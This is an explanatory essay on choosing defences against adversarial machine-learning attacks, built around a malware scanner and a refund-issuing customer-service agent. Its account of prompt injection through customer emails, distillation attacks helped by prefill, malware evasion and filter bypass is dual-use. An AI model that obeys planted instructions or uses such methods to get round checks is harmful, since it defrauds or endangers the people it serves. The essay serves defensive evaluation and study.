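# Choosing a defence against adversarial attacks when its effectiveness depends on the deployment

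## Attacks, defences and the practitioner's problem

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on systems that learn from data, and of ways to withstand them. An adversarial attack is an attempt to make such a system make mistakes, break its operator's rules or reveal something it should protect. A defence is any measure, in the model, around it or in the wider system, meant to make attacks fail or require more resources. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a guide to the field's terms from the US standards agency NIST, counted more than 11,000 papers in the field from 2021 to July 2024.

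Many of those papers propose a defence and report how well it performed. Each score comes from a test on a particular model and particular data, against an attacker with particular powers. A deployment includes the model and its interface, data, users, surrounding software and likely attackers. If these differ from the test conditions, even the best score may be of very little use in choosing a defence.

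### Two systems

Gmail scans email attachments for malware, meaning programs and documents that do harm when someone opens them. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) describes the scanner's design. Running the best detectors on every file would take too much computation, so the scanner works in stages. A fast check first looks for signatures, the telltale features of known malware. If it finds none, a classifier identifies the file's type and routes the file to a more thorough scanner specialised for that type, such as one for PDFs or Windows programs. *Magika* (2024), the paper that introduced Google's file-type classifier, puts the volume at hundreds of billions of files a week.

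A hypothetical but ordinary shop uses a language-model agent for customer service. An agent is a language model with tools, which here are software functions for looking up orders and issuing refunds. This one reads customers' emails. Its user is the shop, and the customers are third parties, although nearly everything the agent reads comes from them.

### What the attacker touches

An attacker who can reach only the input will try evasion, which means altering the input at run time so that the model errs but the input still serves the attacker's purpose. For example, an attacker might change a few bytes of a malicious document so that a detector classifies it as clean, though it still does its damage when someone opens it. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. The best-known ones are images, such as stop signs that a vision model classifies as speed limit signs.

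Poisoning happens earlier, in the training data. If the scanner's makers retrain it on files that outsiders submit, an attacker can submit misleading files to distort what the next version learns. In a backdoor attack, which is a form of poisoning, the attacker plants training examples in which a trigger pattern, such as a square of white pixels in an image, always goes with the label the attacker wants. The finished model behaves normally until an input contains the trigger. Vassilev and colleagues point out that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both the training data and the later input.

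Language models can be attacked in another way because they receive their instructions and the material to work on as one stream of text. In a jailbreak, the user gets the model to do what its developer forbids. In a prompt injection, a third party plants text in a web page, document or email that makes the model act against its user. A customer who hides a command to the refund agent inside a complaint is attempting a prompt injection. Vassilev and colleagues call this "indirect" prompt injection, and call it "direct" when the user types the instructions. It is more useful to reserve "prompt injection" for planted text, because the user is usually the victim in those cases.

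In model extraction, an attacker sends a model many queries and infers its design or parameters from the answers. Vassilev and colleagues cite work that recovered the internal dimensions and one layer of commercial language models from queries alone. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. Developers routinely do this with their own models, but it becomes an attack when an outsider uses it to copy a model against the owner's wishes. A copy also helps with evasion, because an attacker with a decent imitation of the scanner can test files on it privately and send the real scanner only those that get past the copy.

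### Access, tests and numbers

An attacker with white-box access can see the model's parameters, the numbers set by training. Anyone has this access to a scanner whose model can be downloaded publicly. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and observe outputs, which is all a customer can do with the refund agent. Grey-box attackers have partial knowledge, and may know the architecture but not the parameters. Academic attackers often assume more access than real deployments grant, but limiting attackers to black-box access does not guarantee safety. According to Nasr and colleagues, they can still adjust the attack query by query, or prepare it on a different model and hope that it also works on the target (a transfer attack).

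How a tester picks the attacks matters just as much. A static test uses a fixed set of attacks collected before the defence existed or without regard to it, such as last year's malware run through this year's scanner. An adaptive attack is designed to beat the particular defence, as when a tester studies how the scanner works and edits files until they pass. The two can produce very different results for the same defence, as happened with twelve published defences in 2025. Vassilev and colleagues want researchers who propose a defence to try to break it themselves, but concede that this work is slow, difficult and often not done.

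Four numbers recur in the results.

- Attack success rate is the share of the attacker's goals that a judge (a person, a rule or another model) counts as met. If testers seek refunds on 100 orders that do not qualify, send one email for each, and three pay out, the rate is 3%. With ten emails per order it would probably be higher, though nobody had touched the defence.
- Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a classifier still labels correctly when an attacker may alter them within a stated limit. Suppose a scanner gets 99 files in 100 right as they come, and 60 once testers may change fifty bytes in each. Its robust accuracy is 60%, and a more skilful tester might push that down further.
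- The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that a defence blocks or flags. Five clean invoices stopped out of 1,000 makes 0.5%.
- Utility is how well the defended system still does its ordinary work, for example the share of genuine refund requests that the agent settles correctly.

A test made up entirely of attacks doesn't measure utility, so utility is easy to forget. Li and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, found that language models with defences against prompt injection lost up to 40% of their accuracy on material unlike the defence's training data. The defences often reacted to wording that merely resembled an attack.

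### One filter, two deployments

Suppose a vendor sells a filter, a classifier trained on past attacks that blocks inputs resembling them. The mail provider and the shop each install a version of it.

The mail provider's filter faces people who send malware for a living. They can open an account and practise by mailing files to themselves. They can also change a file as much as they like. An attacker who alters a photograph has to worry that a person will notice heavy changes, but Nasr and colleagues observe that whether a file is malware doesn't depend on how it looks to a person. If it still does harm, a version with 1,000 altered bytes is as useful to its sender as one with ten.

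The shop's attacker is more likely to be a customer who has an order number and wants money. The input is ordinary prose, which can be rephrased endlessly, and some honest customers will write angry, commanding emails that resemble attacks. Unlike malware, an instruction can be harmful or legitimate depending on who sends it. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of language models in hiring, gives the example of an instruction to waive a mandatory qualification and shortlist a candidate, which is an attack if it comes from an ordinary evaluator but a valid exception if it comes from an authenticated administrator. The same applies when an email asks the refund agent to overlook the returns deadline. A filter that checks only the text cannot tell whether a customer or a manager sent it, even if the filter scored well on a test set of attacks.

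The harm from errors also differs between the two deployments. At the low end of the mail provider's volume, 100 billion files a week, a false positive rate of one in 10,000 would stop ten million harmless files every week, too many for staff to review. A shop with 1,000 emails a day could tolerate a rate a hundred times worse, because only ten customers a day would wait for a human reply. A missed piece of malware may take over a computer, while a wrongful refund costs the shop the price of an order. The mail provider cannot control how malicious an attachment is, but the shop can cap the sum that its agent may pay without approval, which limits the loss even when the filter fails completely.

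Whether the filter works therefore depends on the deployment, so the people who run such systems have to find out for their own case. According to the evidence, they mostly have trouble doing so.

### What practitioners can tell about their own systems

Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, interviewed 21 data scientists and data engineers to learn why companies so rarely defended their models. They recruited through Upwork, a freelancing platform, and left security out of the advertisement to avoid attracting people interested in it. The interviews averaged 80 minutes. The interviewers asked participants about their work and projects before asking about attacks, which let them see whether anyone would raise the subject unprompted.

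Nearly half of the participants did not know of adversarial machine learning. Only one had evaluated a model for its weaknesses to such attacks, nobody monitored a running model for them, and only one had put a defence in place. Yet real attacks have happened. Mink and colleagues list people who poisoned the malware detection of VirusTotal, a file-scanning service, so that it labelled harmless files as malware, and others who fooled a financial company's face recognition. Participants did do some informal testing, and one promised colleagues a treat if they could break the model. Such tests turn up odd inputs but would likely miss an attack that somebody had computed.

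Two participants misjudged their risk because they had the wrong attacker in mind. One worked for a company that offered its models through an exposed interface, and believed that adversarial examples would require a break-in to the company's back end. They require only black-box access, which the interface gave to every client. The other, whose models predicted credit scores and property prices, relied on the company's security team as a first line of defence, although a client with permission to query a model can extract data from it without breaking in.

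Mink and colleagues chose their sample for variety and do not claim it represents the profession. Other studies report broadly similar findings. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) cites interviews in which almost two thirds of practitioners rated security as important or very important, but 24% had heard of none of the common attacks they were asked about. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, found that concern about attacks was associated with a background in security but not with one in machine learning, though they surveyed only 12 professionals.

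These findings are partly out of date. Mink and colleagues interviewed people who built sales forecasts, image classifiers and transcription services, and a developer in 2026 is much more likely to have heard of prompt injection. More recently, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers of agent products at IBM for *The Perils of Agency*. Seven of them worked in customer support, and all had already worked on the risks of their products. Each took one risk that their team had tried to reduce and mapped its causes, its consequences and the controls against both.

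Even this group had gaps in awareness. Nine of the 35 described agents as too new for organisations to have established practices or expertise, which left developers to identify the risks by their own judgment. Ten struggled to assess their risks because they lacked ground truth to test against or doubted that a general benchmark would resemble their live system. One said that their specialised agent needed its own test examples, but the client could not supply enough. Thirteen found that mature controls did not exist yet. Seventeen worried that the controls were inconsistent, since many also ran on language models. One said, "you are introducing another point of failure". A control that suited one agent could also fail to cover another. For example, some developers made their agents' actions reversible, which helps only where an action can be undone. A refund might be recoverable from a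 regular customer's account but not from a stranger's.

The study is limited to a single company, and the risks it covers include plain errors as well as attacks. Lee and colleagues picked people with experience of risk work, so comparing their numbers with those of 2023 can't show that awareness has risen. The difficulty of assessment does carry over. It persists among people who know about the risks and have tried to deal with them.

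Markovic (2026), in *Botnets, adversarial attacks and data poisoning top leaders' AI threat list*, reports a survey by the consultancy PwC in which 3,934 business and technology leaders felt less ready for attacks on AI systems than for any other cyber threat. Zeltser (2026), in *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report*, describes answers from over 300 security professionals, who most often secured AI with general-purpose tools they already had and least often with products made specifically for AI security. Such tools may be sensible for the refund agent, where an ordinary payment limit helps a lot. They would not help a scanner against evasion, because the attacker doesn't break a password or enter a network.

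Published tests may not show which defence will work in a particular deployment. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia and Oguine (2026) interviewed 22 people who design and evaluate datasets for red teaming, the practice of deliberately attacking a system to find its faults. The interviewees tended to overlook the context of use, the type of interaction and the specific user, all of which distinguish one deployment from another. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* notes that most research on attacks concerns evasion, while practitioners worry most about poisoning and model theft.

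Even within one kind of attack, scores from different papers can't be compared directly. Vassilev and colleagues call results on defences against evasion and poisoning "routinely incomparable", because the papers use different assumptions and methods. A filter that let through 20% of attacks in its paper may still be a stronger defence than one that let through 5% in another, if its testers tried harder to get past it.

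## Describing the attacker that a defence must stop

A buyer comparing a filter that let through 20% of attacks with one that let through 5% needs to know what kind of attacker each was tested against. A threat model describes what the attacker wants and knows, what access and budget they have, and what they can change. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) uses the headings goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy, which largely overlap with these. Splitting capabilities into access, budget and permitted changes helps because a test can be realistic about one of them and unrealistic about another.

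For the mail scanner and the refund agent, a first attempt might look like this:

| | Mail scanner | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Deliver a file that infects the recipient's computer | Get a refund on an order that doesn't qualify |
| Knowledge | How malware scanners generally work, plus whatever the provider has published, such as a version of its file-type classifier | The returns policy, and the fact that a language model reads the mail |
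| Access | Can mail files to their own account and see which ones arrive | Can send emails and read the replies |
| Budget | Weeks of work, many accounts, thousands of test files | An evening, and a few emails before someone at the shop notices |
| Permitted changes | Anything that leaves the malware working | Any wording that still gets the right order refunded |

Each entry in the table is a guess about the attacker, and a different guess can call for a different defence. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, sort attackers' goals into three kinds. An attack on integrity makes the system wrong about particular inputs, as in both columns of the table. An attack on availability makes the whole system perform so badly that nobody can use it, and an attack on confidentiality extracts the model or its training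 data. The shop's cap on payouts limits the loss from a fraudulent refund, but it doesn't stop a rival from flooding the agent with mail until honest customers can't get an answer.

The attacker may not need the model to make a mistake. Apruzzese and colleagues describe research in which real self-driving cars stopped for flat "phantom" figures of people. The cars responded as their makers had intended, so these stops would not have counted as errors in a test of the model's accuracy.

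The terms "white-box", "grey-box" and "black-box" do not reliably describe what an attacker knows and can access. Apruzzese and colleagues read 88 papers from four leading security conferences and found that one paper used "grey-box" for an attacker who knew everything about the model except its training data, while another called the same kind of attacker "white-box". Some "black-box" attackers had no data resembling the target's, while others already had models for the same task. Apruzzese and colleagues would drop these terms and state, for each component of the system, what the attacker knows and whether they can read it or write to it. For example, the shop's customer can write to the inbox and read the replies, but cannot read the agent's instructions or write to the order database.

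Going through the system component by component is useful because attackers rarely face a bare model. Facebook's spam defences first check whether a script is posting, then whether the account obtained its permissions legitimately, then whether it behaves like a normal user, and only then what the post contains. A blocked spammer typically can't tell which check failed. An attack that sends the content classifier hundreds of quick variations would probably fail at the first check.

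*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which participants wrote emails to try to make an email assistant, much like the refund agent, send an unauthorised message. They knew which defence they faced and how it worked, how the assistant chose emails to read, and what counted as success. They could not see the assistant's output, its standing instructions or the exact name of the tool they had to trigger. After each attempt they learned which steps had worked, and failed attempts carried no penalty. Over two rounds, 839 people made 461,640 attempts, an average of about 550 each.

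The contestants had many more attempts and much better feedback than the shop's customer has, but unlike the customer, they couldn't read the agent's replies.

Researchers often measure an attacker's budget in queries, which can be misleading. Apruzzese and colleagues studied a 2021 competition to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors without changing the pages' appearance. Four teams succeeded with all ten. The winners, a team of two, used only 320 queries but took 42 days, partly because they waited to see how their rivals did. One person finished third with 608 queries in 12 days. The fourth team sent 9,982 queries, apparently by automation and with little human effort. A limit of 1,000 queries would have stopped the fourth team's approach but not the winners'.

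### Small changes to images, working changes to malware

Much of the theory of evasion comes from research on images, where the attacker is usually allowed to change each pixel by only a few shades. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) points out that such distance limits are meaningful mostly in computer vision. Altered malware only has to keep working, which according to *Tarallo* (2025) means that it must be a valid program that still does what the original did.

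Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, distinguish attacks in feature space from attacks in the problem space. A detector first turns a program z into a list of numbers φ(z), called its features. One feature might be 1 if an Android app asks for permission to send text messages and 0 if it doesn't. In a feature-space attack, the attacker looks for a change δ to this list such that the classifier labels φ(z) + δ harmless. To use that change, the attacker also needs a real program with the new features, and producing one is a problem-space attack.

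This second step is easy with images, because the attacker can set each pixel independently. With software, there is usually no way to work back from a list of features to a program, and adding one feature tends to bring in others. For example, an inserted call to an Android function needs valid parameters and supporting code, which have features too. The attacker aims for φ(z) + δ but ends up at φ(z) + δ + η, where η represents the "side-effect features". These features can raise or lower the classifier's score, and the attacker usually can't calculate them in advance.

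Pierazzi and colleagues list four things that an attack of this kind has to specify:

- the transformations available to the attacker, such as adding code but not removing it;
- the behaviour that must survive, which in practice means a set of tests, because no general procedure can decide whether two programs do the same thing;
- how plausible the result must look to a person who inspects it;
- the processing it must withstand before it reaches the model, such as a step that strips out unused code.

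There is a proof that a problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists within the same constraints. The converse holds only if the attacker can also produce any feature change they like.

A wrong set of permitted changes can make a defence look too good or too bad. If testers let the attacker alter only fifty bytes, they will overrate a scanner that faces people who can add thousands. If they don't check that the altered malware still works, they will underrate the scanner. *Phantomware* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which a scanner catches every working variant of a malware sample, so no attack on that sample can succeed, whatever the attacker's budget. In practice nobody can check every variant, so a failed attack doesn't show that a scanner catches them all.

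Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026), in *DroidBreaker*, measured how far researchers had overrated attacks on Android detectors. Earlier researchers had often counted an attack as successful if the altered app still installed and started. Scano and colleagues ran original and altered apps on a real phone and compared the system functions that each one called. One published attack had an 84% success rate against Drebin, a widely studied detector, but only 28 of 50 altered apps behaved as before. Allowing for this, they put its real success rate at about 48%. They also tried the attack that Pierazzi and colleagues had published with their constraints. After one repair to its code, the attack produced 100 apps that all installed, but none of the 50 they tested ran until they repaired the code again.

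Their test is strict, since an app fails if some of its original calls don't appear during a four-minute run. Even so, Scano and colleagues' own attack, which makes smaller and more careful changes, evaded the Drebin detector 94% of the time, or an estimated 86% after the same allowance.

The refund email has fewer constraints because nobody has to compile it, but it still has to achieve the attacker's goal. In the contest run by Abdelnabi and colleagues, an email succeeded only if the assistant retrieved it, the defence missed it and the assistant called the right tool with the right details. About 29,000 distinct emails triggered the tool, but only about 3,000 of them also got past the defences. Detectors often catch wording that is blunt enough to influence the model, so a test that checks only whether emails go undetected would overrate the attacker here too.

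### One defence against copying, and several verdicts

In distillation, an outsider copies a language model by training another model on its answers. The attacker's budget and access matter a great deal here, but limits on permitted changes hardly matter because the attacker can send any prompt. Some researchers propose defending against distillation by altering the model's answers so that they stay useful to customers but make poor training material. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026), a study from ETH Zurich, examines how the assumed attacker affects whether one such defence is judged to work.

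Three items, (Q, D, P), describe the attacker. The query budget Q is the total number of calls to the model. The data budget D is the number of different prompts the attacker has. The interface profile P covers what the attacker can send, what the provider does to the output, and what the attacker receives. The description sets no limit on what the attacker does on their own computer, because the provider can't limit it. Earlier evaluations sent each prompt exactly once, which made Q equal D without anyone having decided that it should. But an attacker can resend a prompt much more easily than they can produce a good new one.

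The defence is antidistillation sampling, which other researchers proposed in 2025. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a set of probabilities. The defence replaces the model's probability p(y) for token y with a new one:

p̃(y) ∝ exp( log p(y)/τ + λ·Δ(y) )

Here τ sets how random the output is. Δ(y) estimates how much training on token y would worsen a copy, and the defender calculates it with a small stand-in for the attacker's model. The strength of the defence is λ. When λ is zero, the model generates text as usual, and raising it makes the answers worse for both copiers and customers.

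Libon and colleagues kept the original setup, in which a 3-billion-parameter "student" model learns from the answers of a 7-billion-parameter "teacher". They used D = 5,231 school mathematics problems as prompts, 70% of a standard dataset. They focused on five values of λ at which the teacher still solved at least 70% of problems. At the largest of these values, the defence looked good in the original evaluation because the teacher's accuracy fell by about 20% and the student's by about 40%.

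They began with the same weak attacker, who has Q = D = 5,231 and sees only text. The altered answers often contain long runs of repeated text, which the attacker can delete before training. Deletion alone raised the student's accuracy well above the published figures. In the original evaluation, training on answers from the stronger settings left the student worse off than not training on them at all, so an attacker would have had no reason to steal them. After deletion, training on the answers improved the student at all five settings. The threat model was the same, but the original testers hadn't used everything it allowed. Using some of the 5,231 calls to retry wrong answers added little.

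Next they raised Q in steps from D to 4D (20,924 calls), with the same prompts. At the three weakest settings, a Q of 2D was enough for the student to recover almost all its lost accuracy. Libon and colleagues conclude that Q alone can make the difference between a 40% loss and a loss of a few percent. This somewhat overstates the effect of Q, because the 40% loss comes from the strongest setting and an attacker who didn't clean up the answers.

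Finally, they let the caller write the start of the model's answer, a feature called "prefill" that some providers offer. With a single ordinary word as the start, the student gained about five more percentage points at every query budget, and at the larger budgets it recovered almost fully at all five settings. The defence changes the teacher's choice of token most easily when several tokens are about equally likely, and a fixed first word makes the tokens that follow more predictable. According to Libon and colleagues, DeepSeek's interface offers prefill, while Anthropic removed it from Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 onwards. A provider that adds prefill as a convenience for developers could therefore weaken this defence without changing it.

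#### How large a budget to assume

If the verdict depends on Q, the tester has to choose its value. Libon and colleagues suggest basing it on how often an honest customer would ask. Because the defence spoils some answers, a customer who needs a correct one must sometimes ask again, and there is no reason to assume that an attacker would ask less often. The "matched-utility budget" is therefore D multiplied by the average number of tries a customer needs. If customers needed 1.5 tries, the attacker would get about 7,850 calls for the 5,231 prompts. A stronger defence spoils more answers, so the tester must grant a larger budget. At the stronger settings, this budget let the student recover almost completely.

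The estimate is rough because Libon and colleagues interpolated the results from the budgets they had tested. It also leaves out problems that the teacher couldn't solve in 16 tries, so the true budget would be larger. To retry wrong answers, the attacker must know which ones are wrong. That is simple for school mathematics with an answer key, but much harder for essays or advice, where extra calls might help less.

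The first of their three rules for choosing a threat model is to base budgets on what a real attacker could afford, compared with their next-best option, such as training a similar model from scratch, and not on the size of a benchmark. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three AI laboratories of having over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is roughly 3,000 times the 5,231 calls of the original evaluation, but under 700 exchanges per account, so a limit on each account would have to be very low to stop such a campaign.

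The second rule is to test the defence behind the interface it will have when deployed, and to test again when that interface changes. For example, if the shop's agent begins to explain why it refused a refund, attackers get feedback they didn't have before, and last year's test no longer describes the deployment. The third rule is for researchers, who should report how a new defence does against several attackers.

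### Assumed attackers and real ones

Research on evasion has tended to assume that attackers have more access than most real systems give them. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry and asked what outsiders could access in their systems. About a third (32.8%) let outsiders send queries and see the outputs, and a quarter (25.1%) gave them no access. Only 4.1% exposed both the model and its inputs, which white-box evasion requires. The share rose to 34.6% when access to the model wasn't required.

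Participants' query limits also differed from those in research. Of 11 published black-box attacks, eight needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of participants set a limit in that range. Most allowed no queries, fewer than 100, or an unlimited number. The overlap is larger than 4.8%, because an attack that needs 500 queries also works where there is no limit, and about 29% of participants allowed at least 100. The gap looks wider for poisoning. Thirteen of 16 papers altered 10–30% of the training data, while fewer than 11% of participants took that share of their data from public sources.

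The survey data are from 2023, and many participants skipped questions. Grosse and colleagues excluded people who only used products like ChatGPT, so the survey provides little evidence about agents like the refund agent, which anyone with an email address can query.

"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients", by Apruzzese and colleagues, examines what attackers do in practice rather than what their access would allow. The researchers reviewed pages from July 2022 that a commercial phishing detector had passed to human analysts because it was uncertain. They stopped once they had found 100 pages that might be adversarial examples, after looking at about 4,600. The phishers had blurred, cropped or stretched company logos, changed the style of the company's name, or left the logo out. None of this requires computing gradients, which an attacker with access to a model can use to work out how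 to change each part of an input to increase the model's error.

Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they can't prove how these pages were made. The sample also leaves out really effective adversarial examples, because a page that made the detector confident it was harmless would never have reached the analysts.

Reports from companies are similarly sparse. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) reports the experience of 139 practitioners. About 17% said that someone had circumvented their AI systems, but only five described something the researchers could identify as an attack on machine learning, and two of the five doubted that it was deliberate. In another of the five cases, workers who labelled training data at a partner company felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. They needed no technical skill, and a threat model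 that considered only outsiders would have missed them.

In 2026 Google searched the public web for known prompt injection patterns. The data came from a repository of two to three billion crawled pages a month, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, and the search concentrated on static sites such as blogs and forums. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes the finding that most injections came from individual site authors who seemed to be experimenting or playing pranks. SecurityWeek reports that malicious attempts had increased over the preceding months but remained fairly unsophisticated. However, a search for known patterns will mostly find unsophisticated attacks, and results from blogs and forums may not apply to a shop's inbox, where a successful email pays the attacker.

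### The case for assuming a stronger attacker

Even if most attackers today are crude, a defence may have to last for years. Apruzzese and colleagues want companies to consider what an attack would cost and who would bother to mount one, but they concede that nobody can rule out powerful attackers in the future, and they think it appropriate for researchers to test against attackers who know everything about the system.

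It is also hard to keep attackers from learning how a defence works. Pierazzi and colleagues assumed an attacker with perfect knowledge, following Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that security shouldn't depend on hiding how a system works. Abdelnabi and colleagues told contestants how the defences worked, partly because real attackers can also read about them.

Attacks that require skill can also become easy once someone automates them. Scano and colleagues tested their automatic attack on the commercial scanners that VirusTotal hosts, with ten queries per app and about a minute of analysis for each. On average, 27% of the scanners flagged the original malware and 13% flagged the altered versions. Signing the apps with a new certificate alone lowered the figure to 22%, so the rest of the drop came from the attack. A phisher who blurs logos by hand because it is easy may switch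 methods when an automated tool like this is easier.

The same is happening with prompt injection. Abdelnabi and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to sort successful contest emails into 12 families of technique, then used those families to generate 500 new attacks. Ninety worked against GPT-5.4-mini and ten against GPT-5.2. These success rates are low for a contestant with one attempt, but a customer who can generate emails for almost nothing needs only one to work.

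The shop can assume the worst about an attacker's knowledge by testing its agent against someone who has read the agent's instructions and the description of its filter. It can't do the same for the number of attempts, because that has no maximum, and with enough attempts somebody will probably get a refund. Instead, the shop can choose a limit it can enforce, such as three emails about an order before a member of staff takes over, and test against an attacker who uses all three. It would also have to check that the attacker can't get three more by placing another cheap order.

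## How the main kinds of defence work and what each assumes

Every defence assumes something about the attacker, even if its designers never wrote down a threat model. An operator who knows the assumption can compare it with their own attacker before testing anything. For example, a defence that works only against small changes is of little use to the mail provider, because the sender of malware can make large ones.

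### Adversarial training

In ordinary training, an algorithm shows a model examples and adjusts its parameters to reduce its errors on them. Adversarial training adds a step. Before each adjustment, the algorithm alters the examples to make the model err, and the model then trains on the altered versions with their correct labels. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed the aim as a formula:

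min over θ of E[ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an input, y its correct label and θ the model's parameters. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and E is the average over the data. S is the set of changes that the attacker may make. The inner part is the attack, a search for the change δ in S that makes the loss largest. The outer part is the training, which adjusts θ to minimise the average of this largest loss.

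Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts at a random point in S and uses the gradient to find which small change to each pixel raises the loss. It then takes a step in that direction, moves the result back into S if it has left, and repeats. The trained network is an ordinary classifier that needs no extra step when it runs.

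In their experiments, S allowed every pixel to change by up to a fixed amount. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their best networks were over 89% accurate on handwritten digits but only 46% accurate on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The CIFAR-10 network's accuracy was 64% when the attacker couldn't see its parameters.

If the loss is small for every change in S, no attack within S can succeed, but the search might have missed the worst change. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points for some images and kept finding about the same loss, which led them to conjecture that other gradient-based attacks wouldn't do much better. Even a perfect search wouldn't test changes outside S, because the formula doesn't include them.

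Attackers of malware scanners can easily go outside S. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) describes detectors trained against either PGD, which made small changes throughout the detector's input, or MalGuise, which made a few changes to the program that kept its structure intact. Training against MalGuise gave no protection against PGD, and training against PGD didn't consistently help against MalGuise. The paper concludes that robustness belongs to the "model-threat pairing" and not to the model alone. A difference in the size of the change can be enough to weaken the defence. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports that image classifiers trained against changes of one size perform substantially worse against changes of another size.

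The mail provider could still benefit from training on evasions it has already seen. In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) trained Windows malware detectors on 1,033 adversarial examples. About 95% of later attacks failed, and the detectors were no worse at telling malware from clean files. However, the later attacks apparently came from the same toolkit as the training examples. *Robustness of Machine Learning Systems* (Brink, van Stijn and colleagues), an overview from the Dutch research organisation TNO, describes choosing representative examples as the main difficulty and recommends repeating the training as new attacks appear.

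Training can also make a model look robust when it isn't. In defensive distillation, for example, developers deploy a distilled copy of a network instead of the original. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) reports that this cut the success of attacks on one network from 95% to less than 0.5%, because the gradients that the attacks followed shrank by a factor of 10³⁰. The inputs that fool such a network may still exist. As Brink and colleagues point out, an attacker can train a substitute model and follow its gradients to look for them.

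Language-model developers do something similar when they fine-tune a model to give planted text less authority than the user's instructions. Here the set S consists of the planted instructions in the training examples. It has no clear boundary because nobody can list all the ways to phrase a command, so the refund agent's developers can't tell how far the protection extends beyond those examples.

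### Filters and detectors

A filter sits before or after the model and does not change the model. Usually it gives each input a score and blocks the input if the score reaches a threshold t. Suppose the shop's filter stops 60 of 100 attacks and 1 of 1,000 honest emails at a high threshold. At a lower threshold, it might stop 90 of the attacks and 40 of the honest emails. Lowering t reduces missed attacks but increases false positives, and only a better score can reduce both.

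Researchers often summarise a detector's performance across all thresholds with the AUC, the area under the curve that plots detections against false positives. The AUC is the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless input, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But a deployment uses only one threshold, so the detector with the higher AUC may be worse at the very low false positive rates that a mail provider needs.

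Feature squeezing is a well-known filter for images. It reduces the number of colours in a picture and smooths out differences between neighbouring pixels, which can erase the fine changes that an attack depends on. It can also detect attacks. The system classifies both the original and the squeezed picture, and treats a large difference between the answers as a sign of an attack. Brink and colleagues explain that the attacker then has to make stronger, more visible changes, but warn that squeezing can remove information that the model needs.

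Other detectors look for statistical signs of an attack. *USAD* (2026) tests whether a batch of inputs differs from clean data, and its detector worked well even on attacks prepared against a different model. The experiments used batches of 50 adversarial examples, whereas a mail scanner has to judge each file as it arrives.

Text filters can clean an input as well as block it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes DataFilter, in which a separate model receives the user's instruction and the untrusted text, and removes any planted instructions from that text. This suits an agent that summarises web pages, because web pages rarely need to contain instructions for the agent. Filtering is harder for the shop, where nearly every legitimate email contains a request for the agent. The filter would have to remove a command to ignore the returns policy but keep a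 request for a refund.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) describes MELON, a detector that runs the agent a second time with the user's request hidden. If the agent makes the same tool calls anyway, they probably came from planted text. Zingrillo and colleagues note that MELON is hard to apply to agents that operate a live desktop, because the desktop generally can't be recreated exactly for the second run. It might also raise false alarms at the shop, since an honest customer's request could prompt a refund even when the agent can't see the shop's own instructions.

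All these filters assume that attacks differ from harmless inputs in some way that the filter can measure. They are most likely to miss attacks that lack this difference, and an attacker who knows about the filter can look for such an attack. Chattopadhyay and colleagues found no single mechanism that dealt with every kind of attack on images.

### Defensive instructions in the prompt

The easiest way to defend a language model is to tell it which text to distrust. With sandwich prompting, the developer repeats the real task after the untrusted text, so that the last instruction in the prompt is the developer's. Spotlighting marks or encodes the untrusted text to make its origin clearer, for instance by putting an unusual character between its words. The shop could tell its agent that text marked this way comes from a customer and can't change the returns policy.

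The input is the same email with some added text or marks, and the output is the model's usual answer. The model needs no retraining, and a developer who rents it through an interface can add the instructions in minutes. But the model still receives the shop's rules and the customer's email as one stream of text. The defence assumes that the model will give the shop's part priority, and it fails if planted text gets the model to do otherwise. Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that these methods rely on learned behaviour and provide no hard guarantee.

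### Certified defences: randomised smoothing

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated set can succeed. Randomised smoothing provides one for classifiers, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the largest guarantee that it can give. To classify a picture x, the system makes many copies of x, adds random noise to each, runs an ordinary classifier f on all of them and returns the most common answer. In symbols, the smoothed classifier g is

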